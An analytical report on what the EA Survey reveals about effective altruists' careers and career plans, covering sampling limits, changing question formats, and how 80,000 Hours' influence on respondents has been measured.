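# Careers, Career Plans and the Influence of 80,000 Hours in the EA Survey

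## The EA Survey, its respondents and 80,000 Hours

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Its followers disagree about which problems come first. According to Ballan's summary, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, about 70% of respondents to the movement's own 2024 survey rated global health and poverty a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated the risks from AI that highly. The concern about AI has made the movement politically visible. Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom".

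Much of the information about effective altruists' careers comes from the EA Survey and 80,000 Hours. The EA Survey is a recurring online survey of people who identify with the movement or take part in it. 80,000 Hours is the movement's careers organization and keeps its own records of the people it advises.

### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours is named for the estimated length of a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organization dates its start to a lecture in February 2011 by Ben Todd and Will MacAskill, who were about to leave Oxford and did not know what to do with their own careers. Several people in the audience changed their plans completely, and several asked the pair to start an organization. 80,000 Hours hired a full-time team in 2012 and now has more than 50 staff.

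Everything 80,000 Hours offers to people seeking advice is free. Its website has a career guide, profiles of global problems and reviews of particular career paths. It also runs a podcast of long interviews, a job board listing openings the staff think useful, and a one-to-one service in which an adviser talks through a person's plans and introduces them to others in the field. According to 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, its career services in 2026 also included headhunting for employers and an AI product called AdvisorBot. By early 2026 the website had had over 10 million readers, while the advisers had spoken to a little over 7,500 people. The organization aims the one-to-one service at applicants it considers unusually ambitious and high-performing. A survey respondent who credits "80,000 Hours" may therefore have spent an evening reading the website or had a series of conversations with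 an adviser.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in early 2025 it moved most of its effort to AI. Its recruitment page, *Work with us*, lists its current focus as making the transition to advanced AI go well. The most recent EA Survey opened in December 2024, so its respondents were describing their experience of 80,000 Hours before that change.

80,000 Hours also counts itself part of the effective altruism community, and most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a large funder with close ties to the movement. Until April 2025 it belonged to the same umbrella group, Effective Ventures, as the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has supported the survey and helped to run it. 80,000 Hours has also sent people to the survey, which matters for the questions about its influence.

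### The survey since 2014

A team from the groups .impact and Charity Science released the first survey in May 2014, as Hurford, Reese and colleagues recount in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. Further waves came in 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Rethink Charity published the series up to 2019, with researchers at Rethink Priorities doing much of the analysis. Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in the movement, has run it since. The EA Forum page *Effective Altruism Survey* still describes the survey as "annual", although no wave has taken place in an odd-numbered year since 2019.

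The 2024 wave is the latest, with no sign of a successor as of early December 2026. Rethink Priorities was still publishing results from it in December 2025. A reader commenting on Ballan's summary asked why there had been no 2025 survey. Smaller surveys have run between waves, such as the two on community matters that Rethink Priorities opened in December 2023, but these are separate from the main series.

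The EA Survey recruits respondents by circulating a link, and the 2018 wave is the best documented. Whetstone and Hurford (2018), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, describe distributing the survey for a month through email lists, forums, social networks, websites and personal contact, and tracking which link each person followed. Of the 3,537 people they reached, 1,228 came through the official EA newsletter, 441 through the EA Forum, 426 through a friend's link, 223 through 80,000 Hours and 193 through a Facebook group for jokes about the movement. In 2024 the survey was open to anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was even loosely engaged with the community. The main part took about ten minutes, and people who had taken part in 2022 and given their consent could have some of their old answers filled in.

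The survey reaches more people than its analyses include. In 2018 the team excluded 315 people who did not indicate that they were effective altruists, and the analyses cover 2,607. The rest of the difference presumably comes from people who never finished the survey. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* uses 2,513 valid responses and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* uses 2,166. The total rose to 3,567 in 2022 and fell to 2,078 in 2024. Individual questions often have fewer answers. For example, the 2024 results on causes come from roughly 1,850 people.

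### Who answers, and who does not

None of these samples is random, because respondents are people who saw the link and chose to spend ten minutes on the survey. A pollster who ends up with too few young voters can give those in the sample more weight, because a census supplies the true share of each age group. Effective altruism has no census or membership roll, and its boundary is vague, so researchers can't weight the sample to match the community or calculate an overall response rate. Rethink Priorities acknowledges with nearly every wave that nobody can establish how representative the survey is, because nobody knows the true composition of the community.

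The researchers suspect that the survey under-represents less engaged people. Someone who reads the newsletter and the forum is likely to see the link several times and to care about the result, whereas someone who once read a book about effective altruism may never hear of the survey. The researchers also expect the movement to have many people on the fringe and few at the centre, yet very few respondents place themselves at the outermost level.

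Rethink Priorities roughly estimated from the 2019 wave that the survey reached around 40% of people in several groups, but warned that all of these groups were fairly highly engaged. As a hypothetical example, suppose the movement has 1,000 highly engaged people and 4,000 less engaged ones, and that 40% of the first group respond but only 10% of the second. The sample would then have 400 people from each group, so highly engaged people would be half of the respondents but only a fifth of the movement. Any career they favour would look more common than it is.

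Rethink Priorities has tried to assess how fragile the results are. For the 2020 wave, its researchers compared respondents who had arrived from different sources and looked at traits that might indicate eagerness to take part, such as willingness to be contacted about future surveys. These checks are useful, but they can only reveal differences among people who answered. The 95% confidence intervals on many of the published charts are similarly limited, because they account for chance variation in a sample of a given size but not for skew in who responded. A larger sample does not correct that skew.

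Comparisons between waves also need care. The 2024 sample was 42% smaller than the 2022 sample. If the people who stayed away were mostly the less engaged, percentages will have changed even if nobody's views or job did. In both 2019 and 2020, respondents who had joined the movement longer ago were more engaged than recent arrivals. This may be because people become more involved with time, or because those who never became involved left and stopped answering surveys. It is impossible to tell from a single wave which explanation is right.

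Percentages from the EA Survey describe only the people who answered it. The data are still far better than impressions gathered at conferences, since they consist of a few thousand answers collected in broadly the same way over a decade. Comparisons between groups within one wave are probably more reliable than the headline percentages, though who responds can affect these comparisons too.

### The engagement scale

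Since 2019 the researchers have asked respondents to place themselves on a five-point scale of involvement. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* gives the wording, which runs in substance as follows:

1. No engagement: the person has heard of effective altruism but does not engage with its content or ideas.
2. Mild engagement: a few articles, videos or events, for example about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website.
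3. Moderate engagement: multiple articles, podcasts or events, for example subscribing to the 80,000 Hours podcast or going regularly to a local group. The person sometimes considers the movement's principles when making decisions about career or donations.
4. Considerable engagement: extensive contact, for example attending an EA Global conference, applying for career coaching or organizing a meetup. The person often considers the principles in such decisions.
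5. High engagement: heavy involvement, perhaps helping to lead a group or working at an EA-aligned organization, and heavy use of the principles.

Published comparisons usually fold the five levels into two, with 4 and 5 as high engagement and 1 to 3 as low.

The fifth level of the engagement scale is a problem for studying careers because one of its two examples is working at an EA organization (an employer that respondents regard as part of the movement). Suppose two people have identical convictions, but one joins the staff of an EA charity and the other joins a trading firm to give away half her pay, a choice known in the movement as earning to give. The first fits level 5 word for word, while the second may reasonably put herself at 4, or even at 3 if she never goes to conferences. The finding that highly engaged respondents are more likely to work at EA organizations is therefore partly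 a result of how the question was worded.

The survey's researchers accept that the wording probably explains some of the career differences between engagement groups. They don't expect it to distort the results dramatically, since most committed donors should still reach level 4 and so count as highly engaged. That reasoning seems fair for donors who also take part in the community, but less convincing for those who give a great deal and are otherwise uninvolved.

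80,000 Hours is also tied to the engagement scale, though less obviously. Its website is an example at level 2, its podcast at level 3, and career coaching, which it provides, at level 4. These examples nudge a respondent who has only listened to the podcast towards "low" and one who has applied for coaching towards "high". This will partly explain differences in how people at different engagement levels rate 80,000 Hours.

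Each level of the scale also combines how much a person reads, what they do and how far the principles guide their decisions, which may not go together. People who live near London or San Francisco, where the conferences have been more frequent, can reach the upper levels more easily than equally keen people elsewhere. Still, the answers correlate with behaviour. In 2019, 74% of respondents at level 5 had attended an EA Global conference, compared with almost none at levels 2 and 3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conference is itself an example at level 4. People at the top two levels were also more likely to have posted or commented on the EA Forum, which is better evidence because none of the five descriptions mentions the Forum. The scale is a passable measure of participation in the community, but not of dedication or of how much good somebody does.

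### The changing career questions

The EA Survey has never settled on one way of asking about work, and both the subject and the wording of its questions have changed. In 2020, this was mainly because the team cut several career questions to make room for others that people had requested. A hypothetical software engineer at a bank who gives away a fifth of her salary and hopes to move into academic research on AI safety (work meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI) could therefore be asked about different parts of her career in different surveys, even if her situation stayed the same.

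| Wave | What the career question covered | What she might answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Current field of employment | Software, or finance |
| 2019 | Broad paths she expects to follow, any number of answers; also her skills and experience | Earning to give, and academia |
| 2020 | Current career, any number of answers | For-profit work (earning to give), and building flexible career capital |
| 2022 and 2024 | Main strategy for having impact through work, one answer | Earning to give or research, but not both |

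"Career capital" is the movement's term for skills, credentials and contacts that will be useful later. In 2020, the options for the question about current careers included career capital and "still deciding what to pursue", so the answers also reflected people's intentions to a good deal. Answers to the strategy question reflect intentions even more. A person can name research as her main strategy while still studying for a first degree, so the share who choose research is not the share who work as researchers. Only the 2022 and 2024 waves asked essentially the same career question. In 2024 the team also added a separate question about each person's main approach to doing good, with options such as full-time work on an important cause and effective giving.

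The number of answers allowed also affects the results, by more than people tend to expect. In a hypothetical group of ten respondents, six most want to do research, and five of those six would also consider government policy. Three are interested only in earning to give, and one only in policy. If they can tick everything that applies, research gets 60%, policy 60% and earning to give 30%, for a total of 150%. If each can tick only one box, research and earning to give stay at 60% and 30%, but policy drops to 10%.

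Nobody in the example has changed their plans. Policy was a popular second choice, and the one-answer format leaves out second choices. A path that few people consider, but which those few put first, keeps its full share when the format changes, so it rises in the ranking. Comparing a path's 2019 share with its 2022 share therefore does not show whether the path grew or declined. No correction factor can convert one kind of percentage into the other, because the size of the drop depends on how many people held each path as a second choice, and the one-answer question does not record that.

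## What respondents do for work and plan to do

### Career strategies in 2024

Respondents to the 2024 wave had to name one main strategy for having impact through their work. Research came first with 18.5%, earning to give was second with 15%, and another 14% were still deciding. Since fewer than one respondent in five chose even the leading answer, the sample has no typical career. The answers depended a good deal on how involved people were in the movement:

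| Main career strategy, 2024 | High engagement | Low engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Government and policy | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Organization-building (operations, management) | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| Community building | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Earning to give | 9.8% | 21.4% |
| Not focusing on impact at the moment | 3.7% | 17.8% |

Less engaged respondents chose earning to give more than twice as often as highly engaged ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the wording of the engagement scale, which makes staff of EA organizations more likely to count as highly engaged. The wording is less likely to explain the gap in government and policy, because it doesn't have this effect for civil servants.

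Men chose research (20.2% vs. 14%) and earning to give (17.2% vs. 9.9%) more often than women. Organization-building was the choice of 13% of women but only 7.8% of men, and women were ahead in community building (8.5% to 5%) and in communication (7.5% to 4.1%). Women also seemed somewhat more likely to choose government and policy, but that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

In 2024, respondents also answered a separate question about their main approach to doing good, whether or not it involved their job. Full-time work on an impactful cause was the main approach for 28.7%, effective giving for 26.5%, and building skills for later for 26%. A further 8.6% worked part-time on a cause, and 6.5% weren't devoting much money or time to impact. Far more people therefore rely on giving than describe their career as earning to give. For example, a doctor who chose medicine for other reasons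 but donates a tenth of her salary could count giving as her main approach without describing her career as earning to give.

Engagement mattered even more here. Full-time work on a cause was the main approach of 42.4% of highly engaged respondents, still less than half, and 11.7% of the rest.

### Why earning to give rose after 2022

The strategy question was essentially the same in 2022, so the two waves are fairly directly comparable. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss) reports research at 20.6%, "still deciding" at 19.6% and earning to give at 10.2%. Earning to give therefore rose by almost five percentage points in two years, too large a change to attribute to chance in samples of this size.

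The share of respondents earning to give rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15% in 2024, but their number fell. If everyone had answered the question, these shares would represent about 365 of 3,567 respondents in 2022 and 312 of 2,078 in 2024. Some respondents skipped it, so both true counts are lower. The number who stated their gender is a rough guide to how many people reached the background questions, and using it instead gives 332 and 287. Either way, the count dropped by about a seventh. The share rose because the rest of the sample shrank by about 45%. The people earning to give in 2024 weren't necessarily the same people as in 2022, since some may have switched strategy and others may have been new to the survey.

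The share favouring earning to give rose within both engagement groups, from 5.7% to 9.8% among the highly engaged and from 15.7% to 21.4% among the less engaged. A higher proportion of less engaged respondents in the 2024 wave, who favour earning to give more often, would therefore not fully explain the overall increase.

The published figures also suggest that the balance between the two groups hardly moved. The overall share is an average of the two groups' shares, weighted by their size, and a sample with 55% highly engaged respondents reproduces it in both years:

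- 2022: 0.55 × 5.7% + 0.45 × 15.7% = 10.2%
- 2024: 0.55 × 9.8% + 0.45 × 21.4% = 15.0%

A shift in the high–low mix therefore explains almost none of the rise. This calculation would miss any shifts within each group, such as fewer people at level 2 and more at level 3.

Age is a more promising explanation for the growth in earning to give. The median respondent was 29 in 2022 and 31 in 2024, and undergraduates fell from 17.7% of the sample in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. Older respondents are more likely to have a salary to give away and to have settled on a career. Some of the growth may come from undecided people making up their minds. But even without the respondents who were still deciding, earning to give rises from 12.7% to 17.4%. Decisions alone would explain that rise only if the formerly undecided had chosen earning to give unusually often.

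### The earlier waves

Earning to give was the most common career plan in the first survey. Hurford and colleagues counted 214 people aiming to earn to give in 2014, ahead of 166 in research, 91 in non-profit work, 13 planning a mixture of earning to give and direct work, and 144 with other plans. The 214 were 34.1% of the 628 people who answered, but 26% of all the effective altruists in the sample, because another 185 gave no answer.

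How people reached the 2014 survey may also have raised the figure. At least 288 of the 813 respondents came through a link on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. Non-students who came from LessWrong had a median income of $50,000, compared with $29,400 for those who came from the movement's Facebook group. People with higher incomes seem more likely to find earning to give attractive.

The head counts from the next two waves are hard to convert into percentages. A blog post, *ea donations* (2016), quotes the 2015 survey report as finding that 316 people planned to earn to give. The percentage should be based on the number who answered the career question, which was presumably much smaller than the 2,352 self-identified effective altruists that the survey team at .impact had in that wave. As a share of all 2,352, the 316 would be 13%.

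In the 2017 survey, Thomas counted 405 people who planned to earn to give, which is 22% of the 1,837 responses in Gertsch's report on the same survey. However, 554 people had taken a shorter form mainly about donations. If that form left out the career question, the share of those asked was at least 32%. Sleegers and Moss also describe 2017 as a strange outlier on other questions. We therefore can't draw a reliable trend from 2014 to 2017.

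People who planned to earn to give did not necessarily give much. In the 2017 survey, Thomas found that non-students with this plan had donated a median of $799 in the previous year, about half the median for all non-students. He suggests that many were saving or building career capital to give later. Consistent with this, those who thought it better to act now had given a median of $4,510, while those who preferred to wait had given a median of $712. Because a few donors gave large amounts, the 405 people in this group still accounted for 57% of all the money respondents reported giving in 2016.

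In the 2020 wave, which asked about current careers, the median person who reported earning to give had donated $2,000, or 4.6% of income. About 30% of those earning to give donated at least 10% of their income. Those who had joined the movement by 2014 gave a median of around 20%. The survey has not covered donation amounts since 2020, so it does not show how much the 15% who chose earning to give in 2024 donate.

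Gertsch and Barnett report in *demographics ii* that 43.7% of respondents in 2017 worked in for-profit jobs and 17% worked at non-profits. Academia and self-employment each accounted for just under 10%, and government for 6.8%. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, the most common answer for current field of work was "other", at 14%, and the most common named fields were technology, education and non-profits. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that its list needed more options.

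By 2020 non-students' answers looked more evenly spread. Rethink Priorities found roughly equal proportions in six categories: earning to give, other for-profit work, EA non-profits, other non-profits, government, and think tanks or advocacy. The proportions were only roughly equal, though. Among all respondents, including students, about 15% reported earning to give and about 8% worked at EA non-profits. Two of the six categories were for-profit and people could tick more than one, so the even spread doesn't mean that for-profit work had declined since 2017.

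The 2020 respondents also said whether they were prioritizing career capital or having an impact within the next couple of years. Clearly more respondents chose career capital in the sample as a whole. Non-students were more evenly divided but still leaned towards career capital.

### Planned paths in 2019

The 2019 wave has the most detailed career results. Rethink Charity reports that 1,877 people named at least one broad path they expected to follow. Of these, 709 (37.8%) chose earning to give and 688 (36.6%) chose work at an EA organization, including 219 who chose both. Half of those who answered named only one path. Rethink Charity suggests that having no fallback may have added to the disillusionment over failed applications for jobs in the movement.

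The 37.8% looks enormous beside the 10.2% of 2022, but people could pick as many paths as they liked in 2019. Only 283 picked earning to give and nothing else. That is 15% of the 1,877, and the other 426 had at least one alternative in mind. Had the question allowed a single answer, the 283 would presumably have stayed with earning to give, while the 426 could have gone either way. The result could have been anything from 15% to 37.8%. (A footnote gives the number answering as 1,792, which would raise the lower figure to about 16%.)

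The 15% is not comparable with later waves, even though it matches the 2024 result. The 2024 figure includes people who considered several strategies and put earning to give first, whereas the 283 had considered only earning to give. The 2022 share is below even the bottom of the 2019 range, but this may be only weak evidence of a real decline, because the later question was about strategy and people could answer that they were still deciding.

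Work at EA organizations was even more often chosen alongside other options. Only 147 people, or 8% of those who answered, chose it alone. The most common additional choice was work in think tanks, lobbying or advocacy, which 242 of the 688 people who chose EA organizations also selected.

### Competition for jobs at EA organizations

In 2019, 296 respondents said they had worked at an EA organization, including 207 who currently did. Another 607 had never worked at one but had applied or planned to work at one. Rethink Charity concludes that far more people wanted these jobs than there appeared to be positions, and that this may explain why the jobs were so competitive.

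The conclusion is probably right, though 607 hopefuls for 207 jobs doesn't mean odds of three to one. The 207 are people who already have these jobs, but an applicant's chances depend on how many jobs open up each year. The 607 include people who had applied once and may have given up, and students who might apply in five years. The survey also missed an unknown number of both staff and applicants.

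Rethink Charity labels the remaining 1,610 respondents "not interested", which is too strong because some of them skipped the relevant questions. The three groups add up to the entire sample of 2,513, but only 1,991 people answered the question about having applied to or worked at an EA organization.

Respondents' complaints support the idea of a shortage. Of the 1,756 people who named significant barriers to becoming more involved in the movement, 29% said there were not enough job opportunities that suited them and 23% said it was too hard to get an EA job. Both were among the four most common barriers. The problems differ somewhat: the first could affect a nurse who sees no vacancies for nurses, while the second could affect a well-qualified researcher who keeps narrowly missing out on jobs. People could report both, so the two percentages overlap.

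Interest in impactful work extended beyond these employers. When asked how they would like to become more involved, 58% of respondents chose pursuing a career in a cause the movement favours, which they could do at a university, a government ministry or an ordinary charity.

### Skills and experience

The 2019 respondents also listed the areas in which they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of the 1,206 who answered, 27.2% listed software engineering, 17.7% management, 16.7% mathematics and statistics, 10.9% operations (the administrative running of an organization), and 9.8% government and policy. Fewer than half of the full sample answered this question. Many of the others were probably too young to have three years of work or graduate study in any area, so the percentages describe the more experienced part of the sample.

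Skills differed by gender in much the same way as career strategies did later. A third of men had experience in software engineering, compared with a tenth of women. Women were more likely than men to have worked in government and policy (15% vs. 8%) and somewhat more likely to have worked in operations (14% vs. 10%). Management experience was about equally common among men and women. Software experience was especially common among people planning to earn to give (42%), as one would expect, since software jobs pay well.

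Among people who had worked at an EA organization, 31% had management experience and 24% had operations experience, compared with 18% and 11% of all respondents. Rethink Charity tentatively suggests that people hoping for such jobs were short of these skills. But some staff may have gained this experience while working at an EA organization. Without knowing what skills staff had when they were hired, it is hard to say what people hoping for these jobs lacked.

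### Who applied, and who was hired

Rethink Charity used a logistic regression to look for the characteristics that went with applying to an EA organization. This kind of model estimates how each characteristic relates to the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the others are held fixed. People were more likely to have applied if they:

- had a degree, or had completed or started a PhD
- had attended an EA Global conference
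- had received coaching from 80,000 Hours
- belonged to the EA Forum or had posted on it
- lived in the United States
- were vegetarian or vegan
- were women

Students, older people and people with high incomes were less likely to have applied. The model showed no clear link between applying and race, years in the movement, full-time employment or having three years' experience in some field. It explained about 26% of the variation in who applied.

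The largest effect that Rethink Charity states is for attending EA Global, with an odds ratio of about 2.9. Rethink Charity describes attendees as about 2.9 times more likely to have applied, which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of people who had never attended applied, their odds of applying would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.9 gives attendees odds of 0.725, or a probability of 42%, so they would be about twice as likely to apply.

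A second regression, limited to people who had applied, tested which characteristics were associated with ever having worked at an EA organization. Far fewer were than in the regression on applying. Applicants who had organized an EA event or belonged to the EA Forum were more likely to have held a job, while members of local groups were less likely. Degrees helped predict who applied but had no clear link with who was hired. A simpler comparison of current and former staff with other respondents found no association with gender or race, and a slightly smaller share of staff had attended a top-20 university (17% against 20%).

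Qualifications may still matter to employers. The second model included only 309 people, and Rethink Charity calculates that a characteristic would have needed to cut the odds by at least about 30% for the model to detect it reliably. The measure of experience was also crude. The researchers didn't know which jobs people had applied for, so they recorded only whether someone had three years' experience in any listed field. A software engineer with three years' experience would therefore count as experienced when applying for a fundraising post.

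Rethink Charity also cautions that it did not adjust either model for testing many characteristics at once. The first model tested more than 20, so about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. It adds that the effect of income may be misleading, since both the lowest and highest earners seemed less likely to apply than people in the middle.

The most serious limitation is that the survey did not record when anything happened. People might join the EA Forum and then find a job through it, or they might join because their new colleagues use it. They might already live in the United States when they apply for a job, or move there after getting one. The link between coaching from 80,000 Hours and applying is just as ambiguous, because advisers may encourage people to apply, but people who already want these jobs may also seek advice.

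## How much 80,000 Hours influenced respondents' careers

In 2019, people coached by 80,000 Hours were more likely to apply to EA organizations, but most of the survey's evidence about 80,000 Hours comes from broader questions. These cover where respondents first heard of effective altruism, what helped them get involved, and what has helped them have an impact. None of the three measures whether respondents changed careers. For example, a nurse might discover effective altruism through an 80,000 Hours article, spend months reading the website and switch her donations to better charities. She could then truthfully name 80,000 Hours in all three answers without having changed jobs.

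### The 2024 answers

| Question in 2024 | Named 80,000 Hours | Most common answer | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did you first hear of effective altruism? | 15.8% | Personal contact (17.9%) | One |
| What was important for getting involved? | 59.2% | 80,000 Hours | Any number |
| What most improved your ability to have an impact in the past 12 months? | 34.1% | Personal contact (42.3%) | Any number |

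The 59.2% figure for 80,000 Hours comes from a question that let people tick several factors. Those who ticked any ticked 3.73 on average, so 80,000 Hours was usually one influence among several. It was still well ahead of personal contact (45%) and the charity evaluator GiveWell (34.2%).

The 34.1% figure excludes people who selected no influence at all, so the share of all respondents is presumably lower. It also combines four services. The published figures for different groups imply that roughly 16% chose the website, 14% the podcast, 11% the job board and 5% one-on-one advice, with some people choosing more than one. Each would rank below GiveWell (19%) if listed separately. Combining them is reasonable for judging the organization as a whole, but the total is little help in judging its advisers, who speak to only a small fraction of its readers.

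80,000 Hours has grown a lot as a route into effective altruism. In 2014 and 2015, about 3–5% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. In 2024, the figure was 24.6% among respondents who had got involved most recently. The share of respondents who called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved rose from about 20% in 2014 and 2015 to 50.7% in 2020.

Some of the apparent growth may reflect changes in who answered the survey. In 2014, many respondents reached the survey through LessWrong, and 39.1% had first heard of effective altruism there, which left a smaller share for other sources. But recruitment is unlikely to explain all of such a large change, especially as newer cohorts in the 2024 sample also name 80,000 Hours more often than older ones.

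The question about impact goes back only to 2020, and its wording has changed twice. In 2022, 31.4% of respondents named 80,000 Hours, but they could choose at most three influences. The figure rose to 34.1% after Rethink Priorities removed that limit. When its researchers instead calculated each influence's share of all the boxes ticked, they found no big changes between the two waves.

Less engaged respondents were more likely than highly engaged ones to have first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours (18.2% vs. 13.9%) and to say it had recently helped them have an impact (37.1% vs. 31.9%). 80,000 Hours was the less engaged group's most common answer to the impact question, whereas highly engaged respondents named personal contact far more often (60.9%). The website helped more of the less engaged respondents (23.6% vs. 10.8%), while one-on-one advice helped more of the highly engaged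 ones (6.8% vs. 2.6%). The wording of the engagement scale alone would produce roughly this pattern.

Women were more likely than men to say that 80,000 Hours had recently helped them (38.6% vs. 33.3%). The largest gap was for the job board, which 17.6% of women and 8.1% of men selected. Men were more likely to select the podcast (15.3% vs. 10%). The job board is the service most directly connected to a career move, so women's answers may more often involve a job search. However, respondents could have found the listings helpful without getting a job.

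### Respondents who came through 80,000 Hours

In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. People who follow its newsletter closely enough to click on a survey link probably think better of it than most respondents do, so Rethink Priorities recalculated two of the results without this group. The share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, which moved 80,000 Hours from second place to third. The share who called it important for getting involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%, still the highest of any factor. A similar check in 2020 lowered the first figure from 12.8% to about 8% and the second from about 50% to about 45%.

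The excluded respondents, who arrived through 80,000 Hours, must have been very different from the rest. If they answered the question at the usual rate, about 86% of them must have said 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved to bring the figure for the full sample to 59.2%. The same calculation suggests that about 35% of them had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours.

The lower figures may understate 80,000 Hours' influence, since some of the excluded people would have found the survey by another route, and they are as much a part of the movement as anyone else. The check could also exclude too few people. Another 29.4% of respondents came through a direct email, and some of them may have joined that mailing list after following an 80,000 Hours link in an earlier wave. How respondents were recruited may especially affect the newest cohort's 24.6%, since people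 who have just discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours are likely to read its emails.

The problem also affects the figures for the blog Astral Codex Ten, which referred 14.6% of respondents to the survey. Without them, the share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through the blog falls from 8.4% to 4.6%.

### Counting plan changes

The EA Survey came closer to measuring career changes in 2019, when 1,025 respondents (51%) told Rethink Charity that they had changed their career plans because of the movement's principles. This figure doesn't show how many were influenced by 80,000 Hours. Someone who changed plans after reading Peter Singer, a philosopher whose books have brought many people into the movement, would give the same answer as someone who had talked to an 80,000 Hours adviser. Some respondents may also have changed their plans without changing jobs.

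In January 2014, 80,000 Hours asked its users whether engaging with it had caused them to change their career plans significantly, and urged them to be "brutally honest". Of the 206 people who responded within a month, 66 (32%) said yes. Staff then compared people's plans from before and after, removed five cases and added four, for a total of 65.

A person made a "significant plan change" if their confidence in pursuing some mission, cause or next step shifted by at least 20 percentage points, they attributed the shift to 80,000 Hours, and staff found this plausible. Someone who went from 55% to 75% confident of going to medical school would qualify, even though medicine was already the more likely choice. Many of the actual changes were larger. About 40 people who identified as supporters of effective altruism had moved from conventional careers to the kinds that 80,000 Hours recommended.

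Twenty-eight people had already taken significant steps, such as starting a new job or donating more, and eight had taken small ones. Most of the others either left the question blank or said it was too soon. 80,000 Hours concluded that most of the changes had led or would lead to different behaviour, which may have been right but was partly a forecast.

The 32% doesn't measure how often 80,000 Hours changed its users' plans, because the organization aimed the survey at people whose plans had changed, and staff wrote to about 20 people individually to ask for responses. Four respondents also said, unprompted, that they found it hard to separate its influence from that of other organizations in the movement. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), which adds cases from coaching and earlier evaluations, lists 107 significant plan changes by December 2013, including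 59 from that year.

80,000 Hours later dropped the 20-point threshold. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* required only that someone say 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Every year or two, staff separately evaluated whether the change was really an improvement and whether it would have happened anyway. Leaving these harder questions out of the monthly count made it easier to keep.

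### Weighting the changes

A simple count treats a student who changes her degree course the same as a researcher who joins a leading institute. 80,000 Hours therefore introduced the impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC), which gave each change a number of points. Staff rated each case by how much they thought the person's impact had increased and how likely the change would have been without 80,000 Hours. In the notes to its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours describes the ratings and proposes new weights:

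| Rating | Typical case | Recorded, 2013–2018 | Original points | Updated points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to donate, or switching degree subject | 1,986 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | Taking a junior job at an EA non-profit | 133 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | Moving into a promising post in a priority career path | 20 | 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | A similar move with about ten times the impact | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

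(A person whose rating rose over time appears in more than one row.)

Staff changed the weights because they no longer believed that an average change rated 1 was worth 1/100 as much as one rated 100. The new weights make it worth about 1/214 as much. The weights are judgements about expected value, which users' reports cannot confirm. Staff with different views about which problems matter could have produced very different totals.

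Most of the points come from very few people. 80,000 Hours estimates that changes rated 100 or more accounted for about 70% of its impact, so a single case could alter the trend. The annual total fell by 23% between 2017 and 2018 under the original weights and by 33% under the updated ones, mainly because 2017 included the only change rated 1,000. 80,000 Hours calculates that without that case, the total would have grown by 28% or 73%, depending on the weights.

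The number of small changes staff recorded depended heavily on how hard they looked for them. They recorded 632 changes rated 1 in 2017 and 487 in 2018, and thought the number fell mainly because they had put less effort into tracking. They had removed several prominent requests for feedback from the website, and the number of people completing an impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909.

80,000 Hours also began formally recording cases where it had made someone's career worse. By the end of 2018 it had found five, and it said there were probably more. People it harmed may be harder to find, since those who regret taking advice have less reason to stay in touch.

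### Shared credit and unknown alternatives

Most people who change careers through 80,000 Hours have other influences as well. In 2018, 22 people with career changes rated 10 told 80,000 Hours how they had found it, and eight of them had come through the wider effective altruism community. Among 13 people with career changes rated 100 in 2017 and 2018, five said advising had mattered most, four said talking to someone in the community, and two said reading 80,000 Hours' research.

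Advising is prominent here, but in the EA Survey far more people credit the website than advising. Advising may matter more for the biggest changes, but staff also follow up with the people they have advised, so they are more likely to hear about those people's successes.

Counterfactual influence, the difference between what someone did and what they would have done without the advice, gives odd results when several groups help the same person. In an example from 80,000 Hours, one group spends 49 hours helping someone to change career and another spends one hour. If she needed both groups' help to change, each can claim the whole benefit, so the total credit is twice the benefit. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither gets any credit. 80,000 Hours admitted that the method was not ideal but had not found a better one.

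Nobody observes the career a person would otherwise have had, so these estimates often rest on the person's own guess. 80,000 Hours may have made a large difference to the prospects of one adviser in the New Zealand government, who was already committed to reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) when he asked for help. He went on to study at Georgetown University in Washington, and thought there was a less than 50% chance that he would have taken this path without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise he would probably have taken a less prestigious course in New Zealand or stayed in government there, still hoping to work on the same problem.

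### The 2022 user survey

In 2019, 80,000 Hours replaced IASPC points with two other measures. The first, "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", estimated how much valuable work a career shift would add. It took hundreds of hours of staff time and lagged by years. It also relied on judgements that often differed between raters, and even when the same person rated a case twice. 80,000 Hours last did the case studies behind it in 2020.

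The second measure, the "criteria-based plan change", is simpler. It counts people who have taken a different job or graduate course and who think there is at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. This is better than counting intentions because it only includes people who have actually made a change.

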